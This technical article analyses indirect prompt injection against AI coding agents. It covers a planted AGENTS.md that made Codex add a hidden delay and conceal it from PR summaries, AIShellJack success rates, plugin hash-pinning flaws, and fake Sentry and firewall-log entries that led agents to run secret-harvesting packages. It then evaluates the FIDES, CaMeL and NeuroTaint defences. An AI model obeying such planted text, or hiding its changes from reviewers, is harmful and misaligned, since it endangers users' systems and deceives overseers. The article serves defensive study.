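The harness loads the instruction file automatically, and the agent's maker tells the model to obey it. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the system message for codex-1, the model behind Codex at its launch that May. OpenAI told the model that AGENTS.md files were a way for humans to give it instructions, and that it had to follow any that covered code it changed. The files could also include instructions for the agent's pull request messages. Only direct instructions, such as the user's request, ranked above them.

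OpenAI assumed that a human had written the file. The model has no reliable way to check this from the text.

### The test on a small Go program

NVIDIA's team wrote a Go program that printed "Hello, World!" using a library the team had also written. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the developer's only request was to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".

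Codex handled the request in a new, isolated container with the agent's internet access off, after a setup script had fetched the library. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the container can use the network during setup to install dependencies. The agent then works offline by default, and Codex removes any secrets configured for the environment before the agent starts.

The library checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. Anywhere else it behaved normally, so a developer who tried it on a laptop would have noticed nothing. The code that wrote the file was in the function that supplied the greeting, so the program had to be run, not just the library downloaded, to trigger it. A package manager that blocks install scripts would therefore not have prevented the attack.

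The planted file told the agent to add a five-minute pause to the start of the program, ignore the developer's request and keep the pause out of its reports. It also told the agent to add a code comment asking any AI tool that summarised the pull request to leave the pause out. Codex added both the pause and the comment. The model that summarised the pull request read the comment and did not mention the pause.

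According to the planted file, its instructions took priority over the user's, which contradicts the order of priority in OpenAI's published system message. Codex followed the file anyway. Neither that order nor the roles that Codex assigns to its inputs force the model to comply. The instruction about the pull request was harder to recognise as an attack because OpenAI had told the model to respect that type of guidance.

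A careful reviewer could still have caught the change, because the pause and the comment were both in the diff, the line-by-line list of changes in a pull request. NVIDIA's listing of the modified program also shows the old greeting, so anyone who ran it would have waited five minutes for the wrong output. A real attacker would probably also let the agent do the requested work. NVIDIA describes a single demonstration and gives no success rate.

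### How the file misleads a workflow map

The attack passed through two files and two models before it reached the reviewer.

```
library code     →  program runs in the build  →  AGENTS.md
AGENTS.md        →  coding agent               →  pause and comment in the code
comment in code  →  summarising model          →  pull request summary
summary          →  reviewer                   →  decision to merge
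```

A map that treats AGENTS.md as trusted because the team wrote it would miss the first line of this trace. The login project's threat model nearly makes this mistake. It lists a maintainer's review as the check between an instruction file's writer and the agent, which is correct for the version in the shared repository. However, the agent loads the copy on disk. Any program that can write to the project folder, including the tests, the build tools and the libraries they use, can change that copy without going through a merge.

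| | Original entry | Corrected entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to the instruction file | Maintainers, or an outsider whose change they merge | Also any program that can write to the project folder |
| Person between writer and agent | The maintainer who merged it | No one, if a program changed the local copy |
| Ease of writing | Hard | As easy as getting code into a build or test run |

Trust in a file therefore depends on who can write to it now. In Denning's notation, if w₁ to wₙ are all the people and programs that could have written to the file since somebody last checked it, then

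class(file) = class(w₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(wₙ).

One untrusted writer is enough to make the whole file untrusted, even if the maintainers wrote nearly all of it.

The taint can also outlast the run. In NVIDIA's test the new file was not part of the repository, so unless the agent committed it, it would have disappeared with the container and the library would have had to write it again for the next task. On a laptop the file stays in the project folder, and Codex reads it at the start of every later run. The file's taint mark therefore has to persist between runs, as it would for a note in the agent's long-term memory.

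Marking only the files the agent edits would not be enough, because the library wrote this instruction file itself. The harness would have to mark every file the build could have changed, which might be the whole project. It could then unmark any file that still matched the version the maintainers had merged. An instruction file with no merged version, such as a new AGENTS.override.md, should stay marked. Codex reads that file in place of an AGENTS.md in the same folder, so an attacker could use it to replace the team's guidance without touching the original.

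The comparison works only if the build cannot alter the record of the merged version. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* (March 2026 copy) lists three folders that stay read-only when the local sandbox lets the agent write to the rest of the project. One is `.git`, which holds the project's history. AGENTS.md isn't on the list, so a team that wants to block writes to it would need to add its own control.

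### OpenAI's reply

On 24 July 2025, OpenAI asked NVIDIA how much risk the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether the change would be visible in the diff. In its answer, NVIDIA discussed the limits of reviewing diffs by hand and AI-assisted attacks that adapt to their target. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond what attackers could already achieve with compromised dependencies and existing language model APIs. It planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this assessment fair because the attacker must already be able to run code.

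The five-minute pause supports OpenAI's argument. The program calls the library every time it prints the greeting, so the library could have caused the pause without involving the agent. Once the team released the program, the library would also run wherever the program ran, with the same access. An attacker who controls such a library gains little by getting an agent to rewrite the program.

An attacker has more to gain if the library is used only during development, like a testing tool or code formatter. Such a library never becomes part of the finished product, and in the cloud container it has no network access or configured secrets while the agent works. But by influencing the agent, it can get the attacker's code into the pull request, which leaves the container. If a reviewer approves the pull request, the code enters the product and would remain there even if the team later discovered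 that the library was malicious and removed it.

The library could try to do this by editing the source files itself, but the agent might notice the edit or mention it in the summary. An agent that follows the attacker's instructions can instead fit the change to the surrounding code and write a description that hides it. With the network off, the library could not call an outside language model to do this work, so OpenAI's comparison with existing services doesn't fully cover this setup.

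NVIDIA also suggests that an attacker might use the route to run code in the automated checks that start when a pull request opens. In the login project, these checks have access to the organisation's secrets.

OpenAI's conclusion is therefore convincing for a library that ships with the product, but less convincing for one that only developers use. Either way, the team should add an arrow from packages to instruction files on its map.

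### The AIShellJack experiments

NVIDIA's test does not show how often agents follow a poisoned instruction file, but *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this for Cursor and GitHub Copilot with a testing system called AIShellJack. In its scenario, a developer downloads a rules file, which works much like AGENTS.md, after an attacker has added an instruction to it.

The team prepared 314 planted instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. They took five rules files from a popular online collection and matched each with an open-source project. In each test, they asked the agent to reorganise the project's code according to the rules and recorded the commands it ran. Each test ran once, with automatic approval on and a three-minute limit.

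The experiments date from May 2025 and used Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses a model itself. The table shows the results for one TypeScript project.

| Product and model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
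| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The attack success rate in Cursor's Auto mode ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. Both named models resisted more attacks in Copilot than in Cursor, which suggests that the harness affected their resistance.

Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the planted instruction, even if it didn't finish the job. They checked a random sample of 339 results by hand, and 89.6% of the successful attacks had run to completion. Some of the actions were fairly harmless. Attacks that only gathered information about the system, such as its settings, succeeded 91.1% of the time in Auto mode. Attacks that sent data out succeeded 55.6% of the time, the lowest rate for any category, although only nine of the 314 instructions did this.

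The developer's request had little effect on how often the planted instructions succeeded. In a smaller experiment with 20 planted instructions, between 15 and 19 succeeded for each of five requests. One of those requests was to rewrite the README and did not mention the rules file. The wording of the planted text mattered far more. One alternative version succeeded zero times out of 20, and another succeeded once. A team therefore can't treat 41% or 84% as the probability that its own agent would obey a poisoned file.

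In another variation, the planted text told the agent to put the harmful action in a source file. The agent wrote code containing the harmful patterns in 277 of 314 tests. A developer who later ran the program would trigger the harmful action without an approval prompt from the agent. The taint would have spread from the rules file to the code, where it could remain after the team deleted the rules.

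The products and models in these experiments are well over a year old. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that Claude Code and Codex could still follow instructions planted in project files when running newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show whether the success rate has fallen.

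### Plugin4Shell and unverified plugin versions

Developers also download skills and plugins, add-ons that can contain both instructions and code. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* cites a scan in which the security company Snyk found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills.

A marketplace can review a plugin before listing it, but the plugin's owner can change the code afterwards. The marketplace therefore pins the plugin to the reviewed version by recording its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code. If the agent checks the hash when it installs the plugin, it no longer matters who can write to the repository, because any change would produce a different hash.

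In September 2026 the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI asked for the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that three of the agents were vulnerable because Git allows a branch, a named line of development, to have a name that looks like a hash. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could use such a name to substitute different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same result.

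The attack could also reach plugins users had already installed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace approved a new version and changed the pin, the agent could fetch the attacker's code without any action by the user.

The attacker first needs control of the plugin's repository. They could publish a harmless plugin and change it later, or take over someone else's. AIR says its earlier research found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their maintainers, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a competing marketplace, which it says was not affected. But Anthropic and OpenAI both released fixes, which supports AIR's account of the flaw.

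The remedy is for the agent to check that the code it fetched matches the pin, and to stop if it doesn't. A marketplace can't guarantee this check because the agent fetches the code. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's response that its own platform blocks branch names that imitate hashes. AIR's researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere.

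Google is retiring Gemini CLI and does not plan to fix it. A team that still uses the tool should assume that whoever currently owns a plugin's repository can rewrite the plugin, even if a marketplace has reviewed and pinned it.

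## The Sentry test with error reports that anyone can submit

A team that checks its packages, instruction files and plugins can still expose its coding agent to an outsider's text through a service it pays for and logs in to. In June 2026 Tenet Security, a security company, demonstrated this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. The company's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls the technique agentjacking and presents it as a new class of attack. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, and NVIDIA had already listed malicious responses from MCP servers as a way for planted text to reach an agent. In Tenet's attack, however, the MCP server was Sentry's own and worked as intended.

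### From a public key to the developer's shell

When a web application fails in a visitor's browser, its developers can't see the failure directly. The page therefore includes code that sends Sentry a report with the error message, a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the error) and other details. The code submits the report using a key called a data source name, or DSN. Every visitor's browser needs the key, so it sits in the page's source code. Nobody can use it to read anything from Sentry, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish.

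Letting anyone submit error reports is reasonable if only people read them, because a false report mostly wastes a developer's time. But an agent that can run commands may act on a false report.

Tenet used a public key to submit an invented error, and Sentry stored it alongside the real ones. According to Heal Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, the sender controls nearly everything in such a report, including the message, the tags and the stack trace. Tenet formatted its text to look like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. When a developer asked an agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the report through MCP, treated the text as guidance and ran the command it contained. The command downloaded a package from the public npm registry and ran it with the developer's permissions.

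```
public key     →  outsider submits a false report
false report   →  Sentry stores it with the real errors
MCP response   →  agent reads it as advice
agent          →  shell, which fetches and runs a package
package code   →  developer's secrets, network
```

Sentry's connection supplied the text, but the agent ran the command with its own shell tool, so a team that assessed only the connection might have found nothing dangerous in it.

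Cursor was among the agents that ran Tenet's package, although it had refused to run a command from an issue in NVIDIA's test the year before. A fix that seems to come from a monitoring service may look more official than one in a stranger's issue. Cursor had also changed between the tests, so they can't show which difference mattered.

### What Tenet counted

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with public keys that would let it submit reports. According to Heal Security, 71 of them appeared in a ranking of the million most popular websites. Any site that reports browser errors to Sentry has to expose a public key, so exposing one isn't a mistake. An organisation is vulnerable to this attack only if it also has an agent that reads its Sentry reports and can run commands.

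Tenet also tested the attack on real organisations, and counted a success when an agent ran its package. This criterion is stricter than AIShellJack's, under which an attack could succeed without running to completion. The package looked for sensitive environment variables (settings that programs read when they start), checked the sizes of files that often hold credentials, and sent a description of its findings to Tenet's server, labelled as a security scan.

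Sources count the results in different units. Tenet reports more than 100 agents, Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports assistants at more than 100 organisations, and Heal Security reports more than 100 confirmed cases of execution. These totals could differ, because one organisation may have several agents and one agent may run the package twice. The targets ranged from individual developers to a technology company valued at about $250 billion.

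The best-known figure is an 85% success rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports it across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* says it comes from controlled tests. It can't be the share of the 2,388 exposed organisations that Tenet reached, because 85% would be about 2,030, which doesn't match the number Tenet reached.

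Tenet also couldn't easily calculate a rate from the real organisations, because when a package never reported back, the agent might have refused the command, the developer might have declined it, or nobody might have asked an agent to look at the error. Dividing 100 by 2,388 gives about 4%, but the denominator includes all those cases as well as organisations that had no connected agent. In the terms Day and colleagues used for planted files, the 85% is closer to compliance, the chance that an agent obeys text it has read, than to the overall success rate. The 100 or so executions show, as a laboratory test can't, that some developers already work with the necessary combination of tools and permissions.

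Both the 85% and the 2,388 are Tenet's own figures, and Tech Jacks Solutions notes that nobody had independently reproduced them. Tenet also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026), it raised $6 million for a product that predicts and blocks harmful actions by agents. Such a product works in the agent's runtime, and Tenet concludes in its report that this is the only place left to catch the attack.

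The report's claim that the attack is invisible to every security control goes too far. A harness that asked before each command would have shown this one to the developer, and a block on unfamiliar servers could have stopped the package from reporting back. Tenet has a better case for the narrower claim that no step in the attack breaks an access rule. The outsider is allowed to submit reports, the agent to read them, and the developer to install packages, so a system that looks only for unauthorised access has nothing to detect.

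### Telling the agent to ignore untrusted data

Infosecurity Magazine reports that agents ran the package even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. One likely reason is that the agents had to decide for themselves which data was untrusted. The false report came from a service the developer had connected and was formatted like that service's own advice, so an agent could trust it and run the command without seeing any conflict with its instructions.

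The developer could tell the agent never to follow instructions in text from Sentry. That would settle how to classify the text, but the model would still have to obey the rule every time, while doing a task that requires it to use the report. Zhu and colleagues' security instructions had a similarly weak effect on Codex.

### Sentry's reply

Sentry's position is known mainly through Tenet, which reported the problem on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one string from Tenet's demonstration, but another attacker could avoid using that string. Heal Security reports that Sentry instead pointed to middleware on the model's side, which is software that checks data before the model reads it.

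Sentry's argument is strong on the question of accepting reports. A genuine error message can include commands, file paths and installation advice, so a filter can't reliably separate real reports from planted ones. A secret key wouldn't work for browser errors because the browser has to hold the key. Tech Jacks Solutions advises teams to replace exposed keys, but the replacement would have to appear on the same public page. Replacing a key makes more sense if only the team's own servers use it and somebody has leaked it.

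The argument is weaker for the MCP server, which Sentry also controls. Sentry can tell which parts of a response came from the sender and which it added itself, so it could return them separately and remove formatting that imitates its own advice. A model might still follow the sender's text, but the harness could at least distinguish it from Sentry's.

### Labelling a service field by field

A team could easily mark Sentry as internal on its workflow map, because the team's company pays for the account, the reports concern the company's own software, and the agent has to log in to read them. Sentry tells users in its documentation to authenticate through OAuth, a standard way to grant a program access to an account, and to check that they have the right permissions in their organisation. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* describes a separate login for each user, with permission to read the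 organisation, its projects and their events.

All these checks control who can read the reports, but not who can write them. To label the source correctly, the team has to work out who determines each part of the response, as in this example.

| Part of the response | Who determines it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Error message, stack trace, tags and attachments | Anyone with the public key | Untrusted |
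| Title based on the error message | Sentry, from the sender's text | Untrusted |
| Number of occurrences | Sentry, but anyone can raise it by sending more reports | Untrusted as a sign of urgency |
| Issue number and time of receipt | Sentry | Trusted |
| Comments | Members of the organisation | Trusted, apart from text they have pasted in |
| Explanation by Sentry's AI | A model that has read the report | Untrusted |

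The title and the explanation are the easiest to mislabel as trusted because Sentry produces both, but under Denning's rule they are still untrusted. The count carries less information, but it could lead an agent to deal with the false report first.

On 13 March 2026, before Tenet published its study, the security company Snyk (2026) audited a skill for working with Sentry. It correctly warned that the issue text, events and attachments the skill fetched were untrusted and could carry an indirect prompt injection. Another audit, dated 26 March, included a similar warning about a skill that read stack traces and messages. The risk rating was medium in both audits. A team that knew the agent also had a shell might reasonably have rated it higher.

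Asking who can write to the report is also useful when the key is secret. Suppose a login page sends its errors from the company's server, with a key that visitors can't see. If the error message quotes the failed username, a visitor can put text into the report by typing it into the login form. The team therefore has to trace the contents of each field to their origin, even when only its own software can submit the report.

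Field labels are useful only if the harness acts on them before the response enters the context. For example, the harness could pass on only the issue number and any file names and line numbers from the stack trace that exist in the project. An outsider could then choose which lines the agent looks at, but couldn't write sentences for it to read. The agent would lose the error message, which is often the most helpful part.

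If the maintainer of the login project connected Sentry to the agent, the team would need to add a row for error reports to its threat model. Anyone who can open the web application could submit an error report, nobody would check it before the agent read it, and its contents could reach the shell. For a request to fix open errors, error reports would tie with the public issue at the top of the ranking.

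### The same flaw in firewall logs and alerts

Tenet extended the work to Cloudflare and Datadog in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes an attack in which Cloudflare's firewall blocks the attacker's request but copies it word for word into its log. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent treats the planted text as a finding and changes the company's DNS records, which can send its web traffic and email to the attacker. Tenet reported that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code on the setup Cloudflare recommends.

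A log of blocked requests is one of the least trustworthy sources on the map, because every entry comes from a request the firewall flagged as suspicious, and blocking a request does not make its log entry safe. The attack also reached a serious sink through an ordinary permission to change DNS records, so removing the agent's shell would not necessarily have prevented it.

The researchers found more than 2,700 public keys that an outsider could use to plant a false alert in Datadog, another monitoring service. They also found that Seer, Sentry's AI feature, repeated the attacker's fix from a false report as its own conclusion, which the coding agent then trusted. On a map that labels services by their owner, the taint would seem to disappear at Seer.

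Infosecurity Magazine reports that half of the Fortune 500 is vulnerable, and that 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. As with the Sentry keys, though, using a service doesn't by itself make a company vulnerable.

### The Azure DevOps finding

The same problem can arise on a development platform, even without a public key. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's platform for storing code, tracking work and running builds. In July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden instructions on the platform could make a coding agent access sensitive data with a developer's permissions.

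Tenet's first attack did its harm through the shell, so it could have worked even if the connection to Sentry had been read-only. In the Azure DevOps case, the attacker could instead exploit the developer's access to data. Even an agent without a shell could be dangerous if it could read private material and put it somewhere the attacker could see.

Suppose a contractor can edit the description of one task but can't open a private repository, while a developer's agent can read both. If the agent follows an instruction in the task description and copies part of the repository into a comment on the task, the contractor gets material they don't have permission to see. Security researchers call a program that misuses its authority for someone else a confused deputy.

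The contractor in this example has an account, so the team can't rely on separating outsiders from members of the organisation. For each field, it has to compare the writer's permissions with those of the agent's login. Giving the agent's login fewer permissions would reduce the gap, even if the planted text still reached the model.

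## Following taint through the model with FIDES and NeuroTaint

A team can label every field of an error report and still not know how to label what the model writes after reading it, because the new text may share no words with the passage that influenced it.

A planted bug report might ask for the project's private settings. If the agent restates the request in its own summary and later acts on the summary, a search for the attacker's wording would find nothing. The report could also claim that the project's tests are unreliable, which might lead the agent to skip them. The effect would then be a missing test run, and none of the report's text would appear in a later tool call.

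### The combined label

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, concludes that the only safe assumption for now is that a model's output carries the combined labels of everything in its context. The same assumption made PandasAI's generated code untrusted.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give every piece of data two labels. The integrity label can record who might have written the data, and when two pieces are combined, the new label lists the possible writers of both. The confidentiality label can record who may read the data, and only people who may read both pieces may read the combination.

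In the following run, the login project's agent reads a settings file that only the maintainer may see, then reads a public issue, and then proposes an action.

| Step | Possible writers of the new text | Permitted readers of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the settings file | Maintainer | Maintainer | Written by the maintainer, readable by the maintainer |
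| 2. Read the issue | Anyone | Anyone | Written by anyone, readable by the maintainer |
| 3. Propose an action | The model, after reading both | Inherited from the context | Unchanged |

At step 3, the agent can't run a shell command if the policy requires trusted input, because a stranger might have influenced the command. It can't reply to the issue either, because the reply might reveal the settings. Both restrictions apply even if the command would only run the tests or the reply would only thank the reporter. The rule catches every influence the labels cover, but it soon blocks most useful work, as the single taint mark did in the login project's threat model.

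FIDES and CaMeL try to avoid this. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both use the dual LLM pattern to keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

### How FIDES handles untrusted text

FIDES comes from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft. Its harness labels each tool result, or separate fields within it, and compares those labels with the label of the planning model's context. Text that would leave the context's label unchanged enters the context normally. If a field would make the context less trusted or more confidential, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

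The planning model can still use the hidden text. It can name the variable as an argument in a later tool call, and the harness fills in the contents when it makes the call. It can also send a question about the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and the answer goes into another variable. If the planning model needs to read a variable itself, it can request an inspection, but its context then takes on that variable's label.

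For the login bug, a run might begin like this:

```
fetch the issue              →  stored as issue_0, contents hidden
ask the quarantined model
which of 12 components
issue_0 concerns             →  stored as answer_0
inspect answer_0             →  planning model reads "login"
read the login code          →  enters the context if trusted
```

The answer is still untrusted, but an outsider can only choose one of 12 values. FIDES can record this limit by adding a data type to the label, so that a yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. A policy could then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but not untrusted free text, influence a sensitive action. The login project's issue reader applied the same idea to one source, while in FIDES the harness can apply it to any variable.

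Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call may send data out only if everyone who will receive it may read it.

A policy can also set different rules for different arguments of the same tool, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in the body. An agent could then summarise strangers' emails and send the summary to the user's manager. A planted email could still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, but it couldn't change who receives it.

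These guarantees cover only direct flows of data, so an outsider who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still infer something about secret data from the agent's decisions. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule, but it would essentially bar any call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read something secret. They also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but those from an unvetted MCP server may not be.

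### FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which contains 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. Completion rates are simple averages over the four environments, measured without attacks.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
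| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 84.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 50.0% |

The policy checks reduced successful attacks to zero for both planners. Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost usefulness, so FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner under the same kind of checks. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, its lead grew to 16 points, because o1 was better at using the variables.

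AgentDojo's automatic judge still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on. Costa and colleagues reached zero by examining such cases by hand and excluding them, in some instances because the policies allowed what the attacker wanted, such as a Slack message with no link. So FIDES stopped every attack that broke its policies, but an action can match an attacker's goal without breaking a policy.

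Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so their map included all of the attackers' entry points. A working team that had overlooked Sentry's error reports would have no list of attacks to check its map against.

The benchmark has no programming environment, and coding agents may lose more than these averages suggest. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the policy blocked the transaction, as intended. A coding agent faces the same problem when it has to follow a new project's setup notes.

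Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the tools return. Such tasks made up 5% of the office tasks but about 44% of the banking tasks. Fixing a bug is strongly data dependent, because the agent chooses its next edit after reading the test output. If the team labels the repository and test output as untrusted, FIDES will hide much of what the agent needs, but labelling them as trusted lets the agent work normally with no protection from a planted test message.

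### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) sets more of the workflow in advance. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, a planning model receives the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python that specifies the steps and how data will pass between them. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text.

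Planted text can change the value of a variable, but it can't add a step to the program. This restriction alone doesn't protect a call's arguments. If the plan sends a report to an address found in a document, an attacker can change the address without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it, and a policy function checks these records before allowing or denying each tool call.

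*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure than removing unneeded tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after that text, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports a completion rate of 77% for CaMeL, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The 77% can't be compared directly with the 50% for FIDES, because the two results come from separate experiments with separately written policies.

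The planning model in FIDES can choose each step after seeing the trusted results of earlier steps. In CaMeL, the planning model writes the program before any tool has returned a result. CaMeL's approach would suit a request to change a version number and open a pull request, since a developer could list the steps beforehand.

A bug fix is harder because the edits depend on errors nobody has seen yet. The program could edit the code and run the tests in a loop until they pass, but it can't specify the edits in advance. If the errors are untrusted, the quarantined model has to propose the edits, which makes the edits untrusted too, and running the tests would then execute untrusted code. A strict policy would stop the loop on its first pass, and a looser one would have to rely on a sandbox.

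### Three kinds of flow in NeuroTaint

FIDES and CaMeL can block an action because untrusted data might have influenced it. After an incident, a team may also want to know which source actually influenced it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which tries to work this out from the log of a run. It looks for three kinds of flow.

**Explicit content propagation** means that material from the source reaches the sink, possibly in different words. In one example, a web page leads a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report. The agent paraphrases the note, so no exact phrase survives, but the report still contains the patient's diagnosis and treatment.

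**Implicit control influence** means that the source changes which action the agent takes, or whether it acts at all, without the source's content appearing in that action. Cai and colleagues describe a search result that presents itself as a new compliance procedure. The agent normally passes its research to a local program, but after reading the procedure it sends the research to an outside server.

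**Asynchronous provenance reuse** happens when the source and the sink are in different sessions or separated by memory. An agent might save a confidential forecast on Monday and use it in a report on Thursday.

NeuroTaint connects these events in a provenance graph. Each node is a tool call, with its arguments, taint labels and session. Each edge is a possible path for the taint, with a confidence score. When the agent writes a note to long-term memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the note. This fills the gap that Jha and colleagues found in existing memory defences, if NeuroTaint can monitor every read and write.

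A path in the graph shows that a source could have influenced a sink. NeuroTaint needs further tests to decide whether it did.

### The similarity test and the removal test

NeuroTaint starts by looking for the source's content in the arguments of the later action. It uses four checks, in order of increasing cost:

1. During the run, it adds a random identifier to each source's text. If the identifier turns up in a later action, the agent has copied from that source.
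2. It measures how much of the wording the two texts share, and raises an alarm at a score of 0.15 or more. Cai and colleagues set this threshold low because tool arguments are often short.
3. It uses a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. The usual threshold is 0.60, rising to 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. It repeats the comparison for separate chunks of the source, because one planted sentence in a long web page has little effect on the meaning of the whole page.

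If all four checks find nothing, NeuroTaint uses the removal test. It replaces the suspect source with a neutral result, such as a message that the search found nothing relevant, and assesses whether the agent would still have taken the action. If not, the source probably caused the action.

Cai and colleagues define this kind of influence by what would happen in a second run without the source. To test for it, they give a judge model both versions of the history and ask it to predict the result, along with its own confidence score, rather than carrying out the second run. The judge has to read the suspect text, so an attacker could try to influence its verdict, just as a user could try to influence PandasAI's safety check.

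When several sources lead to the same action, NeuroTaint removes them one at a time. This could miss an attacker who plants the same instruction in both an issue and a README. Removing either one leaves the other in place, so the judge could correctly determine that the agent would still have acted.

### NeuroTaint's results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called TaintBench to test whether a system can detect real flows between sources and sinks. It contains 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. Tainted information reaches or influences the sink in half of the scenarios. Many of the others also include both a source and a sink, but no tainted information flows between them.

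| | Real flows found | Real flows missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 92 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of real flows that the system found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

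FIDES had a lower F1 than a program that raised an alarm for all 400 scenarios, which would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. This suggests a poor fit between the system and the test. FIDES raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks. Without those four, its F1 would be about 0.58.

Cai and colleagues also depart from the original purpose of FIDES by using it as a detector that takes a path from a source to a sink as evidence of a flow. In Costa and colleagues' system, the planning model would see an untrusted search result only if it inspected the variable holding it, and inspection would make the model's context untrusted. A policy requiring trusted input would then block the redirected research in the example above, even though the benchmark paper lists that case as one FIDES misses. The 92 missed flows therefore can't be read as attacks that FIDES would have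 allowed.

NeuroTaint had its strongest result on memory, where it found 28 of the 30 flows that crossed between sessions or agents, while FIDES found five. NeuroTaint also found 37 of the 40 cases in which a source changed the agent's decision without any of the source's text appearing in the action.

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 TaintBench scenarios where the source and the action were related only by topic. This weakness matters more for coding. When an agent fixes a reported login bug, the report, the code and the pull request are all about logins, so a team might get many such alarms.

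NeuroTaint's developers also created the benchmark, which favours the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was designed to find. However, two of them independently reviewed every scenario template and fixed the labels before comparing the systems. The systems were almost equal on two existing benchmarks that label unsafe actions. NeuroTaint scored 0.994 and FIDES 0.993 on the standard version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on part of ToolEmu. Wang and colleagues classify both papers as preprints without peer review, and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance in an agent's run.

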